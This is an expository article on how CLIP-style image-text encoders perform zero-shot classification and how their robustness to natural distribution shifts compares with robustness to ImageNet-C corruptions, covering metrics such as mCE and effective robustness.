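# Zero-shot robustness of CLIP-style encoders to image corruptions, compared with their gains on natural distribution shifts

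## How zero-shot classifiers work and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "banana" or "goldfinch". Researchers have long built and compared classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose most used version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images, called its clean accuracy, is a poor guide to its accuracy on pictures that differ from the training photographs. Natural distribution shifts, or natural shifts, are differences found in unmodified images, as when a test set consists of paintings or sketches of the same objects. Synthetic corruptions are changes computed on existing photographs, such as added noise, blur or compression. Robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps its accuracy under either kind of change.

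In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. On natural distribution shifts, it lost much less accuracy than standard classifiers, which are trained on ImageNet's labels. Whether this advantage extends to corruptions such as noise and blur depends a good deal on how the loss of accuracy is measured.

### Contrastive training

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate the data. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because the text that accompanies images varies so much. They then tried the easier task of matching whole captions to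 images, which reached a given ImageNet accuracy about four times as efficiently as a simplified version of word prediction.

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the text encoder does the same for a caption.

1. Take a batch of N image-caption pairs. For CLIP, N was 32,768.
2. Compute an embedding for every image and every caption, project both kinds into a space with the same number of dimensions, and scale each vector to length 1.
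3. Take the dot product of every image vector with every caption vector. Because the vectors have length 1, this is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The result is an N × N matrix, with the true pairs on the diagonal and the N² − N mismatched pairs everywhere else.
4. Multiply the whole matrix by a scale factor k, which is itself a trained parameter. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.
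5. Treat each row as a multiple-choice question (which of the N captions goes with this image?) and each column as the reverse question, and penalise low probability on the right answer.

With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{k s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{k s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{k s_{ji}}}\right].$$

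The first term covers the rows and the second covers the columns. Lowering the loss, which uses no list of classes, pulls each image vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch. At CLIP's batch size, each step computes over a billion similarities, of which 32,768 belong to true pairs.

Radford and colleagues trained eight such models from scratch. The models differ in their backbone, the network architecture of the image encoder. Five are ResNets (convolutional networks) and three are Vision Transformers, with names such as ViT-B/16. Apart from resizing the training images, Radford and colleagues altered them only by taking a random square crop. They did not deliberately add noise or blur, so any robustness to these would have to come from somewhere else. The term CLIP-style encoder covers these models and others whose image and text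 encoders were trained together in the same way to give matching images and captions similar embeddings.

### From class names to a classifier

Zero-shot classification uses a trained CLIP model's ability to score how well a caption fits an image. Each class gets a caption, such as "A photo of a {label}." with the class name filled in, and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector. These vectors, 1,000 of them for ImageNet, are computed once and stored. The image encoder turns each new image into a vector, and the classifier predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with it. In symbols, if $f(x)$ is the image vector and $w_c$ is the text vector of class $c$, both scaled to unit length, the prediction is the $c$ that maximises $f(x)\cdot w_c$.

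This is a linear classifier, like the final layer of a standard ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 learns its classifier weights from labelled ImageNet photographs, whereas zero-shot CLIP generates them with its text encoder, so no part of CLIP's classifier has been trained on ImageNet's labels.

The wording of the captions affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" is both a bird and a machine), and single-word captions were rare in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the "photo" template instead of the bare name, and another 3.5 points by averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50. Two papers that test the same CLIP model with different templates can therefore report different clean accuracies, and the difference affects any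 measure calculated from clean accuracy.

In older usage, "zero-shot" meant recognising categories absent from training. Radford and colleagues use it for datasets on which the model was not trained, which is a weaker condition. The query list they used to collect web data included every entry of WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its classes, so the data surely contained many pictures of those classes. They also caution that a zero-shot model can still exploit accidental regularities that its pretraining data share with a test set.

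### The natural-shift test sets

Five test sets recur in this literature. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection process, with images from the same photo site, Flickr, and the same period (*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, 2022). ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A contains web photographs from 200 classes that its makers kept because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

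Even the mildest of these shifts lowers a standard model's accuracy by a fair amount. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019), which introduced ImageNetV2, reported that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the original images to 63.3% on the new ones.

ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so comparing accuracy on it with accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set would mix the effect of the shift with the effect of a shorter class list. A random guess is right 0.5% of the time among 200 classes and 0.1% among 1,000, and the 200 classes may also be easier or harder than the rest for other reasons. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured clean accuracy on the same subset of classes as the shifted set. They also plotted their results against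 full-ImageNet accuracy and found that their conclusions did not depend on the choice. Still, a drop computed without the matching subset is hard to interpret, and some tables in the literature don't report the subset accuracies.

Taori and colleagues chose natural test sets whose labels people had checked. Direct evidence shows that humans classify ImageNetV2 images about as accurately as the original ImageNet images. A perfect classifier should therefore show almost no accuracy gap between the two, so a larger gap would reflect a weakness in the classifier.

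### ImageNet-C and corruption error

The usual benchmark for synthetic corruptions is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 corruptions from four families to the ImageNet validation images. They applied each corruption at five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of the whole set.

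- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper specks.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say the severity of the corruptions ranges from "negligible to pulverizing". They expect people to cope well with corruptions, but at the top severities some images may be hard for anybody to recognise, so a gap of zero is a less obvious target here than on ImageNetV2. They also say that nobody should train a network on the test corruptions, and that researchers who want to tune a method can use four spare ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). This rule is easy to follow when ImageNet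 is the only training set, but it is much less clear how to apply it to hundreds of millions of web images, some of which are already blurred or heavily compressed.

The standard score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^{m}_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $m$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}^{m}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{m}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{m}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{m}_{c},$$

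and authors usually quote the result as a percentage. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, serves only as a yardstick. Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, and dividing by AlexNet's error on each corruption puts the two on a comparable footing. A side effect is that a point of error counts for more on the corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

Since mCE is built from raw error rates, it also charges a model for mistakes on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first:

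$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{m}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{m}_{s,c}-E^{m}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

Relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 corruptions. The original formula has no inner brackets, so it could be read as subtracting the clean error only once per corruption, but the published values fit only the version above. That version also matches Orhan's description in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), which averages the errors over severities before subtracting. The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions, as these values from Hendrycks and Dietterich show (all in per cent; lower is better, and AlexNet is 100 by definition).

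| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The ResNet-50 is far better than AlexNet by mCE but slightly worse by relative mCE, because it starts from a much higher clean accuracy and loses a little more of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". However, a classifier that guesses at random would score close to zero on relative mCE, the best possible value, because corruption barely lowers its accuracy. A model with low clean accuracy can therefore look good on relative mCE and bad on mCE. This matters for zero-shot CLIP models, which often have lower clean accuracy than standard models with the same type of backbone.

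Comparing scores from different papers also requires some care. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error alongside mCE and notes that research groups have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. For instance, the published images were lightly JPEG-compressed after corruption, a step that is skipped when a group computes the corruptions in memory.

### Effective and relative robustness

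Subtracting clean error is a crude way to adjust for different starting points, because it treats a ten-point loss the same at 60% accuracy as at 90%. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost 5. Taori and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model does better under the shift than its clean accuracy would predict.

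Write acc₁(m) for the accuracy of model m on the standard test set and acc₂(m) for its accuracy on the shifted set. Taori and colleagues plotted these two numbers for many standard models and fitted a trend, β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a given clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance above the trend:

$$\rho(m)=\mathrm{acc}_2(m)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(m)).$$

An ordinary standard model has an effective robustness of about zero, however accurate it is. Relative robustness is simpler. If m′ is the model with some robustness measure added and m the model without it,

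$$\tau(m')=\mathrm{acc}_2(m')-\mathrm{acc}_2(m).$$

A useful method should score above zero on both effective and relative robustness. Adversarially trained networks (networks trained on images altered to fool them) can score above zero on the first and below zero on the second. On small changes between neighbouring video frames, Taori and colleagues measured an average effective robustness of +6.7 points for these networks, and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points among the ResNet-50 versions. The networks' accuracy fell less than expected from their clean accuracy, but their clean accuracy was so low that an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the shifted frames.

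CLIP is not a standard model with something added, so applying the second definition to it requires choosing a comparison model. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two formulas and pairs each CLIP model with the standard model of the same backbone type. The paired models can have very different clean accuracies, such as 59.9% for the CLIP ResNet-50 and 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Matching models on clean accuracy instead would change the relative robustness results.

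### Why the baseline is a line on a logit or probit scale

The trend β is a straight line only when accuracies are plotted on a logit or probit scale. The logit of an accuracy $a$ is $\log(a/(1-a))$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The probit is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and has a similar effect. Both stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies bunch together.

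Suppose a shift divides every standard model's odds of a correct answer by three. The models then lie exactly on a straight line on the logit scale, but on a curve in raw percentages. A straight line drawn through the raw percentages of the models at 60% and 75% would miss the other models.

| Clean accuracy (invented) | Odds before | Odds after | True shifted accuracy | Raw straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
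| 30% | 0.43 | 0.14 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 75% | 66.7% |

If β is a line fitted to raw accuracies, an ordinary model with 90% clean accuracy appears to have 8.3 points of effective robustness, and one with 30% appears to have 12.5. The logit fit gives both zero. A hypothetical zero-shot model has 60% clean accuracy and 45% accuracy under the shift, where β predicts 33.3%, so its effective robustness is 45 − 33.3 = +11.7 points. Compared with a standard model that has 75% clean accuracy and 50% under the shift, its relative robustness is 45 − 50 = −5 points. The zero-shot model is therefore more accurate under the shift than its clean accuracy predicts, but less accurate than the standard model.

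On real data, the gain from rescaling is modest but consistent. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found that a straight line fit the ImageNetV2 results with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 on raw axes and 1.0 on probit or logit axes. The improvement was easiest to see where accuracies covered a wide range. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports an R² of 0.984 on raw axes and 0.995 on probit axes for ImageNet, and selects the logit as the best of the three. Taori and colleagues also use the logit.

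The line need not hold, though. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that two line segments on raw axes fit 66 ImageNet models about as well as one line on probit axes, and suggests that the good probit fit may be partly luck. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation stays curved even on probit axes when the data contain spurious correlations, which are cues that go with a class in training but have no real link to it. Taori and colleagues also fitted ImageNet-A in two pieces. Its images are those that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so standard models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance, and scores rise steeply among more accurate models.

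The baseline also depends on which standard models are used to fit it. Around 60% accuracy, where the smallest CLIP models fall, these are a few small or old networks such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet. An effective robustness of one point in this range would be less trustworthy than one of ten points.

### Synthetic and natural robustness across 204 models

Taori and colleagues used these measures to test whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural ones. If it did, researchers could avoid the expense of collecting new photographs. The team evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions in all. They list 78 standard models, 86 that use a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. (These add up to 194; the paper does not explain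 the other ten.) The synthetic conditions included adversarial attacks, style-altered images and 20 kinds of corruption. Most of the corruptions came in two versions, one computed in memory and one from the published ImageNet-C files.

Only the standard models were used to fit β. For the remaining models, effective robustness under corruptions correlated weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a coefficient of 0.24. The coefficient was −0.01 for ObjectNet, and 0.61 and 0.52 for two test sets of video frames. No single corruption type predicted robustness to all of the natural shifts.

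For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 in their collection has 76.1% clean accuracy and averages 41.6% under corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, has almost the same clean accuracy, 75.8%, but averages 58.3% under corruptions, nearly 17 points higher. It even beats a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the ImageNet-C corruptions, which averages 51.8%. Yet its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is −0.08 points, meaning its accuracy there is almost exactly what its clean accuracy predicts.

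Training on extra data improved robustness to natural shifts the most. A ResNeXt-101 trained on a billion Instagram images had 84.2% clean accuracy and an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2. An EfficientNet-B5 trained on ImageNet with adversarial examples mixed in had nearly the same clean accuracy, 84.3%, but an effective robustness of only 0.5 points. Under corruptions, the EfficientNet was more accurate, at 67.8% compared with 63.2% for the Instagram model. The two models differ in architecture as well as data, so the comparison is only suggestive. More data doesn't always help, either. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNetV2.

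One exception in the paper is relevant to CLIP because it involves ImageNet-R, where CLIP has a large advantage. Across all the non-standard models, corruption robustness again correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNet-R (0.35). But among models with a robustness intervention other than adversarial training, the correlation was 0.76. The ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix gained nothing on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness was 10.2 points on ImageNet-R and 14.2 on ImageNet-C. So the lack of transfer is an average result over many methods, and it depends on which natural shift is tested.

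Taori and colleagues mostly asked whether synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness, whereas the question about CLIP is whether good results on natural shifts predict robustness to corruptions. A correlation is the same in both directions, however, and a coefficient of 0.24 is weak support for that prediction. The 0.76 for ImageNet-R would be stronger support, but it comes from augmentation methods and architectural changes that have little in common with CLIP's recipe. As Radford and colleagues point out, almost all the models in the collection had trained on ImageNet at some stage. None was a zero-shot classifier built from captions. Radford and colleagues analysed robustness on natural shifts, where CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between clean and shifted accuracy. Robustness on ImageNet-C had to be measured by running the models on the corrupted images, as Wang and colleagues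 later did.

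## CLIP's measured gains on natural shifts

Radford and colleagues tested their zero-shot models on seven natural-shift test sets that Taori and colleagues had used to evaluate a collection of ImageNet classifiers. Five are the sets described above. The other two, YouTube-BB and ImageNet-Vid, contain video frames. Every zero-shot CLIP model scored above the trend line for standard models, so all had positive effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts).

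In the claim that CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap, the gap is the difference between average accuracy on the seven shifted sets and average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. For example, if a standard model falls from 80% to 40%, a CLIP model that also starts at 80% and closes 75% of the gap would fall only to 70%. The 75% figure is the best case among the CLIP models, and an average over seven sets can hide large differences between them.

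### A ResNet-101 and a CLIP model with equal clean accuracy

Radford and colleagues compared their best model, a ViT-L/14 that takes images 336 pixels wide, with a standard ResNet-101. Both have a clean accuracy of 76.2%, so comparing them doesn't require a trend line. All values are in per cent, and differences are in percentage points.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
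| ImageNet (clean) | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

CLIP's gain on ImageNet-A is almost 13 times its gain on ImageNetV2, partly because the ResNet-101 loses only 11.9 points on ImageNetV2, which limits how much CLIP can gain there. CLIP loses 6.1 points, so it closes about half of the gap. On ImageNet-Sketch, it reduces the loss from 51 points to 16, which closes about 69% of the gap. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch both cover all 1,000 classes, so ordinary clean accuracy is the right baseline for these two calculations. The gains are much less uneven as shares of the gap than in points.

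The same calculation does not work for ImageNet-R, which has only 200 classes. CLIP scores 12.7 points higher there than on ImageNet, but without its accuracy on ordinary photographs of those 200 classes, we can't tell how the change from photographs to paintings affects it. Its 51-point advantage over the ResNet-101 is still meaningful because both models were tested on the same images. Ignoring the class lists would also inflate the overall result. Across the five shifted sets in the table, the ResNet-101 averages 32.5% and CLIP 73.7%, and comparing these averages with the 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet would suggest that CLIP had closed 94% of the gap.

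ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A ResNet-101, which is a deeper network of the same design trained on the same photographs, is likely to repeat many of those mistakes. CLIP was not used to select the images, so some of its 74-point lead over the ResNet-101 reflects how the test set was built. A fairer comparison would use a standard model from another family.

The two models match only in clean accuracy. The CLIP model is a much larger network of a different type, and its pretraining set has about 300 times as many images as ImageNet.

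### Comparing models with the same backbone

Wang and colleagues matched the type of backbone instead. Their ResNet-50 pair shows how the two kinds of comparison can lead to different conclusions. The standard ResNet-50 scores 76.13% on clean images and 62.70% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 13.4 points. The CLIP model with a ResNet-50 backbone scores 59.85% and 52.64%, a drop of 7.2 points. CLIP loses about half as much accuracy but is 10 points less accurate on the shifted images, so the standard model is the better choice of the two for images like these.

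CLIP's lower starting point doesn't fully explain its smaller drop. On ImageNetV2, the standard model's odds of a correct answer fall by 47%, from 3.19 to 1.68. If CLIP's odds had fallen by the same proportion, its accuracy would have been about 44%, but its actual accuracy is 8.6 points higher. This gap is a rough estimate of effective robustness because it uses one standard model instead of a line fitted to many.

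On ImageNet-R, CLIP also has higher raw accuracy, 60.51% against 35.05%, even though its clean accuracy is more than 16 points lower. The next table gives the difference in points for all four backbones that Wang and colleagues could match, with a plus sign where CLIP is more accurate. For the two video sets, they average single-frame accuracy with a stricter score, which counts a frame as correct only if the model also gets the neighbouring frames right.

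| Test set | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | −16.3 | −13.9 | −15.3 | −17.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | −10.1 | −8.2 | −15.4 | −11.6 |
| ImageNet-R | +25.5 | +30.3 | +24.6 | +26.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +13.3 | +15.9 | +9.9 | +10.4 |
| ObjectNet | +4.1 | +11.6 | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-A | +21.9 | +26.7 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| YouTube-BB | +6.6 | +8.7 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
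| ImageNet-Vid | +4.8 | +8.5 | −3.7 | −1.5 |

In Wang and colleagues' results, the two CLIP ResNets beat their standard counterparts on every natural shift except ImageNetV2. The paper says this of the CLIP models in general, but it does not hold for the Vision Transformers. The CLIP ViT-B/32 trails its standard counterpart on five of the seven sets, and the CLIP ViT-B/16 trails on four. CLIP's largest advantage in OpenAI's comparison was on ImageNet-A, but here the CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 49.4% on that set and the standard version 50.6%.

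However, the standard Vision Transformers may not be typical, because a clean accuracy of 84.2% is unusually high for a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Wang and colleagues describe all four standard models as trained on that set, but the two transformers were probably also trained on other labelled data. If so, the right-hand columns compare CLIP with another form of large-scale pretraining. CLIP's clean accuracy is also at least 15 points lower in both transformer pairs, so equal accuracy on ImageNet-A still implies a smaller drop for CLIP.

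All four backbones show a gain on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two sets made up largely of paintings, drawings and other depictions. CLIP has a much smaller advantage in raw accuracy, or none, on the sets of ordinary photographs and video frames.

Larger CLIP models do better on all seven shifts. Wang and colleagues compared the CLIP ResNet-50 with the ResNet-50x16, a version scaled up to use roughly 16 times the computation. Accuracy rose from 59.9% to 70.7% on clean images, from 60.5% to 79.2% on ImageNet-R and from 22.8% to 56.4% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2 the larger model reaches 64.1%, about the same as the standard ResNet-101, although the ResNet-101 is 5.5 points more accurate on clean images.

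### Adapting CLIP to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues also kept the best CLIP model's image encoder fixed and fitted a linear classifier to its features, using ImageNet's labelled training set. Clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy across the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, but ImageNet-A lost 1.9 points, ImageNet-Sketch 2.8, ObjectNet 3.8 and ImageNet-R 4.7. OpenAI's announcement post, *CLIP*, presents this as a test of the idea that ordinary models "cheat" by optimising for one benchmark. Classifiers fitted to a few labelled examples per class were more robust than standard models but less robust than zero-shot CLIP, even when their clean accuracy matched it.

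Wang and colleagues found a weaker form of the same pattern when they changed only the captions and kept the image features fixed. Their method, CLIP-Auto, searches for words that lower the classification loss when added to each class name. In all six CLIP models, clean accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.6 points and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by up to 1.3 points. These changes are small next to CLIP's 25-point gain on ImageNet-R, so the choice of captions cannot explain much of that gain.

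Some of CLIP's gain on the video sets comes from its text-based classifier, which can take any class name. YouTube-BB has broad classes such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. To score a standard model on it, Taori and colleagues pooled the model's predictions for the ImageNet classes that fall under each broad class. For "person", these are baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Radford and colleagues found that building a classifier from each test set's own class names raised average effective robustness by about 5 points, mostly through large improvements on a few sets. This is useful in practice, but it has more to do with matching labels than with recognising unusual images.

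Full fine-tuning, which also retrains the image encoder, likewise reduces the advantage without removing it. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, tested 16 zero-shot CLIP encoders, covering five backbones and six web-based pretraining sets, on the five natural shifts other than video. For each backbone, the zero-shot models were the most robust. Versions fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust but, for almost all the pretraining sets, still clearly more robust than models trained on ImageNet from scratch. The gain is therefore not limited to models trained on OpenAI's private dataset.

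Besides effective robustness, Crabbé and colleagues report a simpler score, the average accuracy on the shifted sets divided by clean accuracy. Models trained only on ImageNet typically keep less than half of their accuracy. In the ResNet-50 pair from Wang and colleagues, the standard model keeps 41% and CLIP keeps 71%. This ratio uses accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it has the class-list problem already described, but CLIP's advantage on it does not depend on a fitted trend line.

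CLIP's advantage may depend on using ImageNet as the reference, though. Crabbé and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shi and co-workers that measured robustness relative to YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr images, and found that none of the models, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. A model trained on ImageNet has an advantage on ImageNet's validation images, so it needs higher accuracy on other datasets to reach the same effective robustness. Because CLIP's gains are measured relative to ImageNet accuracy, the raw accuracies are a useful check on them.

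### The absence of ImageNet-C

The CLIP paper contains no ImageNet-C results. Radford and colleagues mention the benchmark only as an example of a synthetic shift, and they cite Taori and colleagues' finding of weak transfer between synthetic and natural robustness. The 75% figure therefore does not measure how CLIP performs on noise or blur.

### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Accuracy on the natural shifts has risen a good deal since 2021. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Meta encoders with up to 2 billion parameters, trained first on image-caption pairs and then on captioned videos. It reports an average accuracy of 86.6% over six sets: ImageNet's validation images, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. In the 2021 results above, OpenAI's best CLIP model averages 74.1% on the same six sets and the ResNet-101 averages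 39.8%. The average is called a robustness score, but it is plain accuracy and includes the unshifted ImageNet validation images, so a model can raise it without losing less accuracy under a shift.

An intermediate version of the Meta encoder, before any training on video, scores 83.3% on clean ImageNet images, 77.8% on ImageNetV2 and 85.8% on ObjectNet. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 lowers its odds of a correct answer by about 30%, compared with 27% for OpenAI's best model in 2021 and 44% for the ResNet-101. On this mild shift, then, the newer encoder is more accurate than OpenAI's model because its clean accuracy is higher, and it keeps roughly the robustness advantage that CLIP already had. The standard ViT-B/16 tested by Wang and colleagues has slightly higher clean accuracy than the Meta encoder, at 84.2%, but scores 3.7 points lower on ImageNetV2.

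Compared with the 2021 model's, the odds of a correct answer rose by a little over half on clean images but more than doubled on ObjectNet. The two research groups may have handled ObjectNet's class names differently, which could account for some of the larger gain there.

Bolya and colleagues also tested which changes to the training recipe helped, using a ViT-L/14, a fixed set of 2.3 billion image-caption pairs and a roughly fixed amount of compute. Doubling the batch size added 0.6 points on clean images and 1.1 points to the six-set average. Finishing training at a higher image resolution added 0.5 and 1.4 points, and a different way of encoding positions within the image added 0.3 and 0.9. They conclude that clean accuracy benefits more from additional data, while robustness can improve through better training methods. The shifted sets mostly started with lower scores, so some of the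 larger gains may reflect more room for improvement.

The later encoder is a less clean test of robustness to corruptions because the Meta team randomly varied the brightness and saturation of its training images, and a change of brightness is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. OpenAI's recipe only resized and cropped the images. The Meta team's brightness and saturation changes, together with its other image alterations, raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. Meta's 86.6% average does not show whether the extra alterations also help against corruptions, because none of its six test sets contains corrupted images.

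In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an encoder that learns by imitating several specialist networks. It needs fewer than 100 million training images, and they report that it is competitive with leading encoders on recognition and several other kinds of task. They discard training images with severe blur or other visual damage, which removes some of the conditions that ImageNet-C imitates.

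## What pretraining data explains about the natural-shift gains

CLIP differs from a standard classifier in several ways, any of which could explain its lead on natural shifts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They tested only natural shifts, but each cause, if it also affected robustness to corruptions, would lead us to expect different results there.

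| Possible cause | Robustness to noise and blur would then... |
|---|---|
| Size of the training set | grow with the number of training images, whatever they look like |
| Distribution of the training images | depend on whether the training images include noisy and blurred ones |
| Captions during training | improve in any model trained on captions, even captions for ImageNet's own photographs |
| Text prompts at test time | change with the wording of the prompts |
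| Contrastive loss | improve in contrastive models trained on images alone |

Fang and colleagues cited earlier work to rule out training set size as the source of CLIP's effective robustness. Taori and colleagues, and later Miller and colleagues, had trained models on random subsets of a training set. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy, but the models stayed on the same trend line, so their effective robustness did not change. On this evidence, CLIP's 400 million training pairs help explain its accuracy, but not why it lies above the trend line for standard models.

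### Captions for ImageNet's own photographs

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images that had both class labels and real captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, where uploaders had written titles, descriptions and tags. The team recovered this text for 463,622 of the training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text includes the correct class name for 94% of these images.

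They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 backbone on the captions, and the same kind of image encoder with an ordinary classification layer on the labels. Because the images were identical, any difference in robustness had to come from the way the models learned. On most of the shifts, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP models. The model trained on full captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

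Half a million captions may be too few to train a good text encoder, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness. They also tried cleaner text, replacing each caption with a template containing only the class name. Clean accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 48.7%, but the models still followed much the same trend as the classifiers.

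The prompts used at test time made little difference to robustness either. Fang and colleagues tested over a hundred variants on a trained CLIP model, including some that surrounded the class name with random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing random guesses into a model's predictions has the same effect, because a guess is equally likely to be right on a sketch or a photograph. Three methods that learn from images alone with contrastive or closely related losses (SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV) gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

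### Flickr images without a text encoder

The remaining possible explanation was the training distribution. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr images, because CLIP models trained on it have effective robustness. They wanted to know whether training on its images without CLIP's way of using text would produce the same robustness.

1. They started from a network that had been through SimCLR training on all of the roughly 15 million images. SimCLR ignores captions and trains a network to give similar embeddings to differently altered copies of the same image.
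2. They searched each title and description for the name of an ImageNet class or a synonym, and kept only images that matched exactly one class. This left 1,694,125 images, or 11.4% of the collection, covering 953 classes.
3. They trained the network as an ordinary classifier on these labels.

The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model with the same ViT-B/16 backbone, trained on all the captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift, and their effective robustness was similar. Training the classifier still relied on text, because its labels came from captions, but this robustness did not require a text encoder.

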